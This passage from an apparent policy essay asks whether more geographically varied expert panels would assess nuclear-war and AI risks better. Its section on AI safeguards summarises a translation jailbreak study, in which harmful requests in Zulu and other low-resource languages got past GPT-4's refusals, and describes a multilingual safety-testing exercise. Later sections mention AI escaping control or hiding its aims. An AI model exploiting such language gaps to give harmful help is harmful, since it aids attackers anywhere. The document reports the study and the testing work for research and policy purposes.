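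At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee largely avoided judging which studies were more credible. Most researchers agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. That depends on how much of a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove. The committee thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number assumed in the estimate of five billion deaths. The estimated deaths would not simply fall by half, because the amount of soot also depends on the targets.

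The uncertainties accumulate with each step. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, notes that estimates of deaths from a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth.

Most of the dispute about the hazard concerns physics and chemistry, and a scientist's home country gives no special insight into how soot particles clump together or fall in rain. But the hazard also depends on fuel, and the National Academies committee found that researchers know little about what would burn in cities and that this varies by region. An engineer or fire officer in Karachi would know better than a modeller in New Jersey what the city's buildings are made of and what people keep in them. So the objection is mostly right about the hazard, but local knowledge could change the fuel estimate, which is one of the important numbers.

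### The UN's panel on nuclear war

The United Nations is now trying to assess these effects with a geographically balanced group, the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which the General Assembly voted to create in December 2024. UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, reports that 144 countries voted in favour, including China and eight NATO members, while the UK, France and Russia voted against.

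The panel must examine the physical and social consequences of a nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scale, over periods from days to decades. In July 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, they were chosen for leading scientific expertise, impartiality, and "equitable geographical and gender balance". Governments could nominate candidates, as they do for the IPCC. Scientific institutions could too, and there was also a public call for candidates, according to Nakamitsu (2025), *Remarks at the First Meeting of the Independent Scientific Panel*, a speech by the UN's disarmament chief. Ireland and New Zealand, which had sponsored the resolution, paid for the first meeting.

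Going by the institutions named in the announcement, three of the nuclear panel's 21 members work in Latin America, two in Africa, five in Asia, five in Europe, three in the United States, two in Oceania and one in Türkiye. If the Global South means Latin America, Africa, Türkiye and all of Asia except Japan and South Korea, nine members, or 43 per cent, work there. The panel's first appointments therefore gave the Global South almost the same share as it has among authors in the IPCC's seventh assessment, although the two counts define the Global South slightly differently.

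But the list includes nobody from an institution in India or Pakistan, the two countries that fight in most of the famine scenarios. It also includes nobody based in Russia, although Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked on nuclear winter at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, is a member through a university in Saudi Arabia. A panel can be well balanced across continents and still have no member from the places whose cities, farms and governments matter most to its subject. Geographic balance may help the panel win trust, but to fill gaps in the evidence, the UN would have had to identify the gaps first and then look for people who could fill them.

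Some of the panel's members bring knowledge that comes from a particular place. A nuclear war between several countries would be unprecedented, but past nuclear explosions harmed people in identifiable towns and islands. Masao Tomonaga survived the bombing of Nagasaki as a child and spent a career treating other survivors, especially for leukaemia. Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) describes a meeting where Tomonaga presented medical research on cancer, depression and post-traumatic stress among survivors. The biographies in *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also mention Togzhan Kassenova's book on nuclear testing in Kazakhstan and Ausrele Kesminiene-Suonio's part in a review of the health effects of tests in French Polynesia.

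Most of the others' expertise seems to have little to do with location. Ana María Cetto, who chairs the panel, is a Mexican physicist who works on the foundations of quantum theory, and Laura Revell studies atmospheric chemistry in New Zealand. Neither needs evidence specific to her country to be useful. Thobela Nkukwana, an expert on animal nutrition at the University of Pretoria, is an intermediate case, because the biology of feeding chickens is much the same everywhere but South African farms have their own problems.

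People with experience of a place may also have strong views about policy. After the first meeting, in September 2025, Tomonaga told The Japan Times that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless countries gave up deterrence. A reader who supports deterrence may trust Tomonaga's medical evidence less as a result, though that would be unfair. Another member, Manvendra Dubey, who works at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, might reassure the same reader. Appointing both Dubey and Stenchikov probably did more to cover the argument about soot than any balance of members across continents could have.

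A panel can also collect local evidence without giving every affected community a seat. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* states that the panel's members must take evidence from a wide range of people, including affected communities. In April 2026 the panel held a consultation at the UN in New York. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records that participants wanted the panel to include indigenous perspectives, affected communities and younger researchers.

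People from the Pacific islands have particular reason to take part. The United States tested dozens of nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Let us be guided by past harms to prevent future ones* (2026), the Marshall Islands, Samoa and Vanuatu led the effort that persuaded the World Health Assembly in 2025 to let the World Health Organization resume studying the health effects of nuclear weapons. No member of the UN panel works at an institution in any of the three countries.

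The panel has not yet published its report, which should go to the General Assembly in 2027. Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, confirmed that date in April and put the membership at twenty, one fewer than originally appointed. UNODA's calendar entry *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists a session in Geneva in September. The work was still under way in November, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) came out. The panel already shows that the UN can recruit scientists from every region to study a catastrophe with no precedent, but we can't judge whether they will find anything a narrower group would have missed until the report appears.

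### Where AI safeguards fail

Unlike with nuclear war, people everywhere can already use the technology behind AI risk and see some of what goes wrong. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched a network to test AI in their own regions. Much of the relevant regional variation is in language. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example from Rachel Sibande, who works on AI in Africa for the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". An AI system that took it literally could miss that she may need urgent care.

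A fluent speaker would spot this mistake at once, but an English-speaking tester might never think to look for it. Abhishek Singh, of India's government AI programme, said at the same event that developers mostly test their models in English, although India alone has 22 official languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and Chenai Chair, who directs a centre for African language technology, said the centre was working on only 50 of them.

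Safeguards against deliberate misuse also depend on language. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into other languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help for less than 1 per cent of the requests in English and 53 per cent in Zulu, probably because it had learned enough Zulu to answer but had received its safety training mostly in English. An attacker who could try several languages with little digital text succeeded with 79 per cent of the requests. These figures do not describe today's models, because developers have had time to deal with this trick.

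Government AI safety institutes tested the problem more broadly in 2025, in a joint exercise led by Singapore. They gave two open-weight models, which anyone can download, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model graded the answers. The testers found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automatic grader's reliability varied too, so they still needed people who could read the answers.

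Kenya took part in the exercise, which probably helps explain why Kiswahili was on the list. According to Digital Watch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said it was the only country from the Global South in the international group of institutes. If membership influences which languages get tested, many languages will have no member country to argue for including them.

Weak safeguards in one language can endanger people elsewhere. The Brown researchers used an ordinary translation service, so an attacker in Ohio could exploit a gap in Zulu without speaking it. If a model refused to help make a biological weapon in English but agreed in another language, the resulting epidemic could spread anywhere. A Zulu speaker who finds such a gap has therefore found part of a global hazard. Developers could look for many of these gaps with machine translation, but they would still need fluent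 readers to check whether an answer was dangerous or merely garbled.

Misuse takes local forms as well. In countries where many people keep money on their phones, a fraudster may send a fake deposit message, then call to say the money was sent by mistake and beg for it back. With AI, the fraudster could make thousands of these calls in a convincing local accent. An investigator in Nairobi would recognise the scheme immediately, but a tester who had only used bank cards might not include it in a list of dangers.

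Local people may also foresee harms that have little to do with the model's accuracy. For example, Chair suggested that an AI farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places where women have little power. This was a warning, not a finding, but a laboratory test would be unlikely to reveal such a risk.

Natasha Crampton, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led tests to thousands of languages and keep them up to date. A panel of forty people could not represent all those languages, so it would have to draw on networks of local testers. Regional members might be most useful for knowing whom to ask and whose results to trust.

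### Would an AI system escape human control?

The objection is strongest when applied to whether a future AI system would escape human control. No region has experience of this happening with a system powerful enough to threaten humanity. Whether it could happen depends on how developers train a system, what it can do and how well people can monitor it. Researchers can study smaller versions of the problem, for example by testing how models behave when an instruction conflicts with a goal. A well-run test should give the same results in Accra and Amsterdam. The people who can examine the most capable models have the best evidence, and most of them work for a few companies.

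A regional author who joins a panel to assess this hazard should therefore be chosen for knowledge of AI, or for one of the other reasons for inclusion. Living in Ghana or Peru does not give someone special evidence about how an advanced system would pursue its goals, and neither does living in California without access to the models.

Local knowledge might still affect how a global catastrophe unfolded. If an AI system escaped human control and began to interfere with banks or power stations, some countries could probably keep essential services running by hand, while others have already replaced the people who knew how. Engineers who run those services know which countries could do this. These differences would matter little if the system could quickly defeat every human defence, but they could determine whether people managed to stop it if it were less capable or took years to gain influence.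 Experts disagree about which case is more likely, so a panel that looked only at the hazard would implicitly assume the first.

### Do present harms tell us anything about extinction?

Much of the local evidence about AI concerns small-scale harm, such as fraud or bad medical advice. People can reasonably disagree about whether any of it is relevant to extinction.

Those who answer no can point out that present harms and the feared catastrophe have different causes. A swindler wants money and needs living victims, whereas the most extreme fears about AI involve systems that pursue aims of their own. Researchers could not learn whether a future system would resist being switched off from even a thousand reports of mistranslated symptoms. Similarly, they can learn a great deal about radiation from the medical records in Nagasaki, but almost nothing about whether soot from hundreds of burning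 cities would reach the upper atmosphere. Present harms are also much easier to document, so they could fill a panel's report and leave little space for a danger that has produced no victims yet.

Those who answer yes can reply that local failures and catastrophic risks involve the same companies, training methods and regulators. When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, they want it to learn a general rule. A model that refuses in English but complies in Zulu has learned a narrower one. Similarly, many researchers worry about loss of control because a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in situations its training did not cover. Small failures may also reveal how much companies care about safety. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch in India that "there is no penalty of not being safe". If firms can ignore harm to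 patients in Malawi without penalty, they have less reason to build the habits they would need in a worse emergency.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026, and the web page for its *Preliminary Report* warns policymakers that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Assessors who refuse to learn from smaller failures may have very little other evidence to use.

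Present harms are better evidence about some parts of the risk than others. A safety failure in Zulu is modest evidence that safety training does not always generalise, because more Zulu training data might fix it but would do nothing about a system that was hiding its aims. Local evidence is more useful for judging how people would respond to a crisis. Someone who has spent years tracking mobile-money fraud in Kenya can tell a panel how long banks, phone companies and the police take to notice a new scheme, and how often they fail to act on it. That would help the panel judge how well people might cope with an AI crisis that developed slowly, though not whether such a crisis would begin.

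## When a risk has no precedent, does a more varied panel judge it better?

We can learn which weather forecasters to trust by comparing their predictions with the weather over a few years. We can't test estimates of the chance that AI or a nuclear war will wipe out humanity this way. Models and small experiments help, but an assessment of such a risk still depends heavily on its authors' judgement, so it matters a great deal who they are.

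Supporters of broad panels have an argument that does not depend on any region having special evidence. People who think differently tend to make different mistakes. If those mistakes partly cancel out, a varied group could be more accurate than a uniform one, even about something that has never happened.

### When mistakes cancel out

The argument has a simple mathematical core, which Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose several people estimate a number and the group adopts the mean of their estimates. To measure how wrong an estimate is, take its distance from the truth and square it. To measure how much the members disagree, take the distance of each estimate from the group's mean, square it, and average the results. Statisticians call this average the variance. The theorem is an equation:

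group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance

The proof splits each person's error into two gaps, one between their estimate and the group's mean and one between the mean and the truth. Squaring the sum of the gaps gives the square of each gap plus twice their product. The products cancel when averaged across the group, because the estimates above the mean exactly balance those below it. The average individual squared error therefore equals the variance plus the group's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

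The table applies the equation to four panels of three people. The true answer is 10 in every case.

| Estimates | Group's mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 18.67 | 2.67 | 16 |
| 4, 8, 15 | 9 | 21.67 | 20.67 | 1 |
| 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 9, 10, 26 | 15 | 85.67 | 60.67 | 25 |

Suppose the true value is 10. On a panel that guesses 4, 6 and 8, everyone is too low, so averaging barely helps, and the mean misses by 4. The members of a panel that guesses 4, 8 and 15 are slightly less accurate on average, but the one high guess offsets most of the error in the two low ones, so the mean misses by only 1.

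Page found the same effect among seven sets of predictions for the top dozen picks in the 2005 draft, in which American football teams take turns choosing new players. The forecasters' total squared errors ranged from 75 to 235, with an average of 137.3. The variance among their predictions was 102.9, so the error of the group's mean prediction was 34.4, lower than that of any single forecaster. Page notes that a group will not always beat its best member, but its error can never exceed its members' average error.

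That guarantee holds even if nobody ever learns the truth. If a panel cannot tell which of its members is the best judge of extinction risk, taking the mean of their estimates is safer, by this measure, than trusting a member chosen at random. But the guarantee applies to every panel, narrow or broad, so it doesn't help an organiser decide whom to invite.

The last two rows of the table show how variety can do harm. When someone who guesses 26 replaces the person who guessed 11, the panel becomes far more varied, but its mean goes from exactly right to badly wrong. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a two-person example in which the variance more than triples and the group's squared error grows more than fortyfold. In the equation, a new estimate that raises the variance also changes the average individual error. Romaniega criticises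 Page for overlooking this in a lecture, but also quotes a later book in which Page warns against simply choosing the people who disagree most.

A new panel member helps if their estimate moves the group's mean closer to the truth. When a panel forecasts football drafts, its organiser can check past results to see which members' errors offset each other. There are no past results for extinction, so an organiser who adds a dissenter cannot know whether the new estimate will move the mean towards the truth or away from it.

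Squared error can also understate how badly a panel has misjudged a small probability. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 3 per cent and a panel puts it at 0.1 per cent, the squared error is tiny, although the panel has underestimated the danger thirtyfold. The mean can also mislead. If two experts say 0.1 per cent and a third says 10 per cent, their mean is 3.4 per cent, which none of them believes, while their median is 0.1 per cent. Choosing between the mean and the median could easily change a report's headline estimate more than the choice of panel members does.

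### Does diversity beat ability?

Cremer and Kemp's case for a more varied field relies on the bolder claim that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) argued this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

They began with a computer simulation of 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. The "problem solvers" are short routines that search for high values. One routine might check 1, 4 and 11 places ahead, move whenever it finds a higher value, and stop when it finds none. Another might check 3, 7 and 12 places ahead. If routines can check up to 20 places ahead, there are 6,840 possible routines.

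Hong and Page ranked the routines by how well each did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Within a team, each routine started where the previous one had stopped. Over 50 trials, the random teams averaged 96.08 and the teams of the best routines averaged 93.52. The best routines resembled one another and tended to get stuck in the same places, whereas a random team usually included one that could improve on that result. In a version with fewer possible routines, the random team's lead shrank by about half when the teams grew from ten members to twenty.

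Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group of problem solvers will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a bigger pool. They assumed that no problem solver ever makes a solution worse, that none can always find the best solution alone, that whenever one gets stuck, another can find an improvement, and that one problem solver is better than all the rest.

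The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagined six problem solvers and unlimited copies of each. Fifty rolls of a die would pick a random group of fifty that almost certainly includes all six, who by assumption can always find the answer together. Keeping the best fifty from 10,000 rolls would almost certainly give fifty copies of the same solver, who by assumption cannot always find the answer. The random group wins, but the example relies on copying people, which real hiring cannot do.

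Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, and she concluded that the benefit came from randomness rather than diversity. Romaniega later proved an opposing theorem, in which an able group beats a diverse one once members can disagree and one member of the diverse group can make a single mistake. But nobody in the able group ever makes a mistake, so this result depends on its assumptions about as much as the original theorem did.

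After replicating the simulations, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

Hong and Page's theorem assumes that all problem solvers recognise a better solution when they see one. This assumption receives less attention than others, though it matters most for assessments of unprecedented risks. If one solver finds a solution worth 90, the next can tell that it beats 85. But if one panellist raises an estimate of extinction risk from 1 to 5 per cent, the others cannot check whether that is an improvement. The theorem does not cover this situation, so a panel should not cite it as proof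 that its estimates are sound.

The model better fits the work a panel must do before estimating how likely a disaster is, which is to think of the ways it could happen. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that diverse groups tend to search more widely because their members start in different directions, though many of those lead nowhere. If a power engineer describes a way for an AI system to disrupt an electricity grid, a computer scientist who would never have thought of it may still recognise it as plausible. Variety is therefore more likely to improve a panel's list of dangers than its estimates of their probability.

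*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier psychological studies found diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability mattered more in hard technical problems. A probability is a quantity, so this is encouraging for broad panels. But researchers could only establish this using questions with known answers, and nobody can say how far it extends to questions without them.

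### Nationality and ways of thinking

Even if varied thinking improves a panel's judgement, nationality is a weak sign of varied thinking. Hong and Page warned that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust. Page was more hopeful in 2007, arguing that experience and culture shape how people think, so diverse identities often bring diverse ideas. The same panel could have both more diverse ideas and these problems working together.

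"Diversity" has several meanings, and *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing them leads to unjustified conclusions. A panel could be diverse in the sense that every region has the same number of seats, or that seats are proportional to population, which would give Asia far more members. Neither arrangement ensures that members reason differently, so they may still all err in the same direction.

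People inside the IPCC disagree about whether variety improves its judgement. Valérie Masson-Delmotte thinks it does. An interviewee in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* thought that the right six white European men could write "a very good report", but that it would have a fraction of the impact because nobody would see it as representative. The same interviewee said that a vote first picked out the best-qualified scientists, the support unit then proposed people to improve regional balance, and roughly the last fifth of the places went to missing disciplines. For a risk without precedent, it might make sense to look for missing disciplines much earlier, because training probably affects how someone reasons about such a risk at least as much as nationality does.

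### Do experts in different regions disagree?

A Delphi study could help show whether experts in, say, Africa and North America judge these risks differently. In such a study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of one another's answers and reasons.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. For each risk they knew about, out of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards,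 and again assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective steps.

Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5 per cent, falling to 12 per cent with pragmatic safeguards. An event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (as a single severe hurricane can), or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, so these figures are not estimates of extinction.

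Of the 211 experts whose regions Saeri and colleagues report, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia, 15 from Oceania, 6 from the Middle East, 3 from Latin America and the Caribbean, 2 from Africa and 1 from elsewhere. North America and Europe together accounted for 79 per cent. Africa and Latin America, which have about a quarter of the world's people, accounted for five experts.

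Neither the main results nor the list of supplementary files includes a breakdown of the ratings by region, and one would be of little use for the poorer regions. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so some risks may have had one African rater or none. Two people are too few to show what African experts think. Someone could use the study's public data to compare North Americans with Europeans, given enough information on where each respondent works, but the debate about inclusion is not mainly about those two groups.

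The way the researchers recruited experts could also have made the panel less varied. They invited people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and accepted volunteers. People often nominate colleagues who share their concerns, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do. If nearly all the experts on such a panel err in the same direction, averaging their judgments will do little to correct the error, even if the experts come from 37 countries.

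An older survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, did find a regional difference, though about timing rather than danger. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers from Asia gave it an even chance within about 30 years, and those from North America within about 74. The gap suggests that region can matter a great deal to experts' expectations about AI. It does not show which group was right, or whether they would have disagreed as much about the risk of catastrophe.

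There is better evidence that the type of expert matters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, specialists in various risks spent months exchanging arguments with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting nearer events. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent. An organiser who wants a spread of opinion therefore has better reason to mix specialists with general forecasters than to mix regions.

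The superforecasters earned their record on questions that had answers within a few years, so it is not a strong reason to side with them on forecasts that run to 2100. Waiting until then won't settle the matter fairly either, because the forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the lower forecast will always score better, however great the danger was.

Researchers could at least find out whether regional differences exist. They would need to put the same questions to a few dozen experts from each region, with a similar mix of disciplines and employers, in languages the experts use comfortably. If African and European machine-learning researchers gave similar answers while economists in both places disagreed with them, region would look less important than discipline. Until someone does this, nobody can say with confidence that a more international panel would estimate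 existential risk differently, let alone better.

### Does broad agreement mute warnings?

Some people fear that a broad panel would be worse than a narrow one at raising the alarm. If scientists from dozens of countries have to agree on every sentence, they may settle on wording mild enough for everyone to accept, which could be disastrous if it understates a risk of extinction.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues reviewed cases in which climate scientists had underestimated the effects of warming, particularly in the IPCC's work on physical science. They found fewer overestimates. They suggested that scientists value restraint and moderation so highly that they tend to prefer the less alarming of two defensible predictions.

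Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, made a related complaint with other colleagues in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They argued that researchers had badly neglected the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide collapse or extinction, and that IPCC reports gave less attention to warming of 3°C or more than its likelihood warranted. They blamed the focus on the Paris Agreement's lower targets, the difficulty of studying complex risks, and scientists' fear of seeming alarmist, which they thought the IPCC's search for consensus could make worse.

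Critics of broad panels sometimes treat this as evidence against including more countries, but varied membership, consensus and government approval are separate features, and an organiser can choose any one without the others. For example, six like-minded Europeans could insist on unanimity, and a hundred people from every region could each publish their own estimate.

A more varied panel won't necessarily give weaker warnings, because its new members may be more or less worried than the existing ones. The caution that Brysse and colleagues describe comes from professional habits that scientists share, not from variety, so a narrow panel of eminent scientists might be more cautious than a varied one.

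A demand for consensus is more likely to cause the problem. Suppose three experts put the chance of some disaster this century at 1, 5 and 20 per cent. If the panel may publish only what all of them accept, the strongest warning it can give is that the chance is at least 1 per cent. If a fourth expert who says 0.1 per cent joins, the strongest warning becomes at least 0.1 per cent. The more varied panel gives a weaker warning here, but only because of the consensus rule.

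The same rule makes it harder for the panel to reassure people. It could not agree that the chance was below 5 per cent, because one member thinks it is 20 per cent. It would have to publish a range from 0.1 to 20 per cent, which honestly reflects the disagreement. But the panel may find such a range embarrassing and leave the subject out, and many readers would then assume there is nothing to worry about.

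Something similar happened with sea level. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because it found too little published research to estimate it. The IPCC disclosed this in the summary, but anyone who remembered only the range would have missed one of the most worrying possibilities. The shortage of research mattered here at least as much as the need to agree, and both would affect an assessment of advanced AI.

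Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which is a separate influence and easier to trace. If a warning appears in a chapter but disappears from the approved summary, the delegates most likely removed it. If it never appeared in the chapter, they probably weren't directly responsible, although chapter authors may have softened it because they expected objections. Not all delegates push for milder language.

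Saeri and colleagues did not require the experts in their Delphi study to agree on how severe a risk was. The panel gave alarming estimates, and its members disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. This fits the view that warnings are not weakened when nobody has to negotiate them. But the study attracted people who were already worried about AI, which could explain the high estimates equally well.

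### Keeping disagreement visible

A panel can reduce these problems without becoming less varied. The simplest step is for members to write down their estimates privately before discussing them. A confident speaker, or the member who writes the best English, then has less chance to sway the others. This also preserves different approaches for a while, which *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* recommends for group problem-solving in general.

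The panel should then publish the whole range, including the estimates from before the discussion. If the people who guessed 4, 8 and 15 when the answer was 10 each move halfway towards the group's mean of 9 after hearing the others, they will say 6.5, 8.5 and 12. Their variance falls from 20.67 to 5.17, so they seem much surer of themselves, but their mean is still 9 and the group is as wrong as before. A reader who sees only the later figures will think the members agree because they know more, when they were only being polite.

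Members who still disagree should be able to record their dissent and their reasons. Bommasani notes that IPCC reports may describe alternative interpretations, and that the published review comments preserve objections from individual experts. Few ministers will look for an objection among thousands of comments, so a serious dissent about a catastrophic risk belongs in the summary. But a member with ties to an AI company, or to a campaign against one, could dissent from everything to create doubt. The panel can limit this by requiring dissenters to give evidence and letting other members reply, as in a scientific journal.

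A panel can also ask some of its authors to examine the worst plausible cases. Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. Such an assignment lets cautious scientists write about extreme outcomes without seeming to predict them. If governments must approve the summary, the panel could publish the scientists' own version beside it so readers could see what the delegates changed.

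None of this will help much if the experts' disagreements stay vague. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 specialists to examine how researchers might estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks and some kinds of loss of control. They found that researchers disagree about both the scenarios and the numbers that go into them, and usually express their uncertainty in narratives instead of explicit probabilities. A policymaker reading these narratives cannot tell whether the researchers think the chance of harm is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

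Nuclear engineers assess rare accidents by breaking them into steps and estimating the probability of each, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* did in 1975. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method can be applied to AI unchanged, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while general-purpose AI systems may fail in ways nobody has listed. Even a rough version would show more clearly what experts disagree about.

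Suppose an attack requires an AI system to provide dangerous help and then requires the attacker to use it successfully. One expert gives these steps probabilities of 50 and 2 per cent, and another gives them 2 and 50. Both put the overall risk at 1 per cent, so they seem to agree. But the first would probably put more effort into stopping attackers after they get help, and the second into preventing the AI system from helping them.

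If the panel averaged the experts' estimates for each step, it would get 26 per cent for both steps and an overall risk of almost 7 per cent. That is much higher than either expert's own estimate of the overall risk, so compromise can make a report more alarming. The panel would do better to publish both sets of numbers so that readers can see where the experts disagree.

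## Can people outside a few firms and countries assess frontier AI?

To estimate the chance that an AI system would help an attacker, an expert needs to know what the system can do. Few people can find this out first-hand, because a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable models and decide who may examine them. Sceptics of a broad panel conclude that authors from most of the world could do little but read the companies' reports and take them on trust.

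### Who builds the models

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN AI Panel, collected the main figures on this concentration for 2025.

| | Notable AI models produced | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known clusters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 75% |
| China | 35 | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 10% |

Companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models, so most American academics are outsiders too. The frontier is probably more concentrated than the table shows, because notable models include some that are not among the most capable, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. The computing figures leave out any clusters that their owners have kept secret.

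Other countries would struggle to catch up quickly, even with plenty of money. A single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in making AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs AI chips.

China makes it harder to describe this as a divide between North and South. Most definitions place China in the Global South, so the South produced roughly a third of the notable models. But a scientist in Malawi has no more access to an unreleased Chinese model than to an unreleased American one.

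### What an assessor needs

Assessing AI involves several tasks, and most of them do not require the ability to build a frontier model.

| Task | What it needs | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Building a frontier model | Enormous computing power, data and specialised engineers | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Testing a model | Access to it, skill in designing tests, and money or computers to run them | The developer's staff, plus the government institutes and outside evaluators it lets in; for open-weight models, anyone with the skills and equipment |
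| Weighing published evidence | Technical training and time | Trained researchers in many countries, though some countries have very few |
| Judging the consequences | Knowledge of the institutions and people affected, and a basic grasp of AI | People in every country |

IPCC authors mostly weigh published evidence and judge consequences, and most have never built a climate model. An AI panel would still benefit from a few members who have trained a frontier model, because they know about problems that developers run into but rarely write up.

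Outsiders can weigh published evidence more easily in AI than in some other fields. AI researchers post many of their papers free online, so outsiders avoid much of the trouble with library access that IPCC authors in poorer countries had. Developers also publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and report the results of safety tests.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews many of these cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the American company Anthropic that its newest models posed a low risk from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). But Mowshowitz disputed the company's decision that the models had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, citing an estimate by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. In one biology exercise,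 no team using the model produced a report that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz asked what score would have crossed the company's threshold.

A well-trained reader in Dhaka could have made the same points, but neither reader could have known what Anthropic had left out of the card.

Assessors judging AI's consequences need to know more about society than about the inside of a model. The UN AI Panel cites research that found employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The technology is much the same in both countries, so an explanation would have to come from people who understand how employers in each country hire, train and dismiss staff.

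People who understand the consequences still depend on others to learn what the models can do. A central banker in Peru could describe what would happen if an AI agent disabled the country's payment system for a week, but could not say how likely an agent was to succeed. Someone would have to test the agent, which is the hardest part for outsiders.

### What developers know and others don't

Frontier developers design most of the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. According to the UN AI Panel, the public depends largely on developers' goodwill because AI has nothing like the independent testing that medicines and aircraft go through. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

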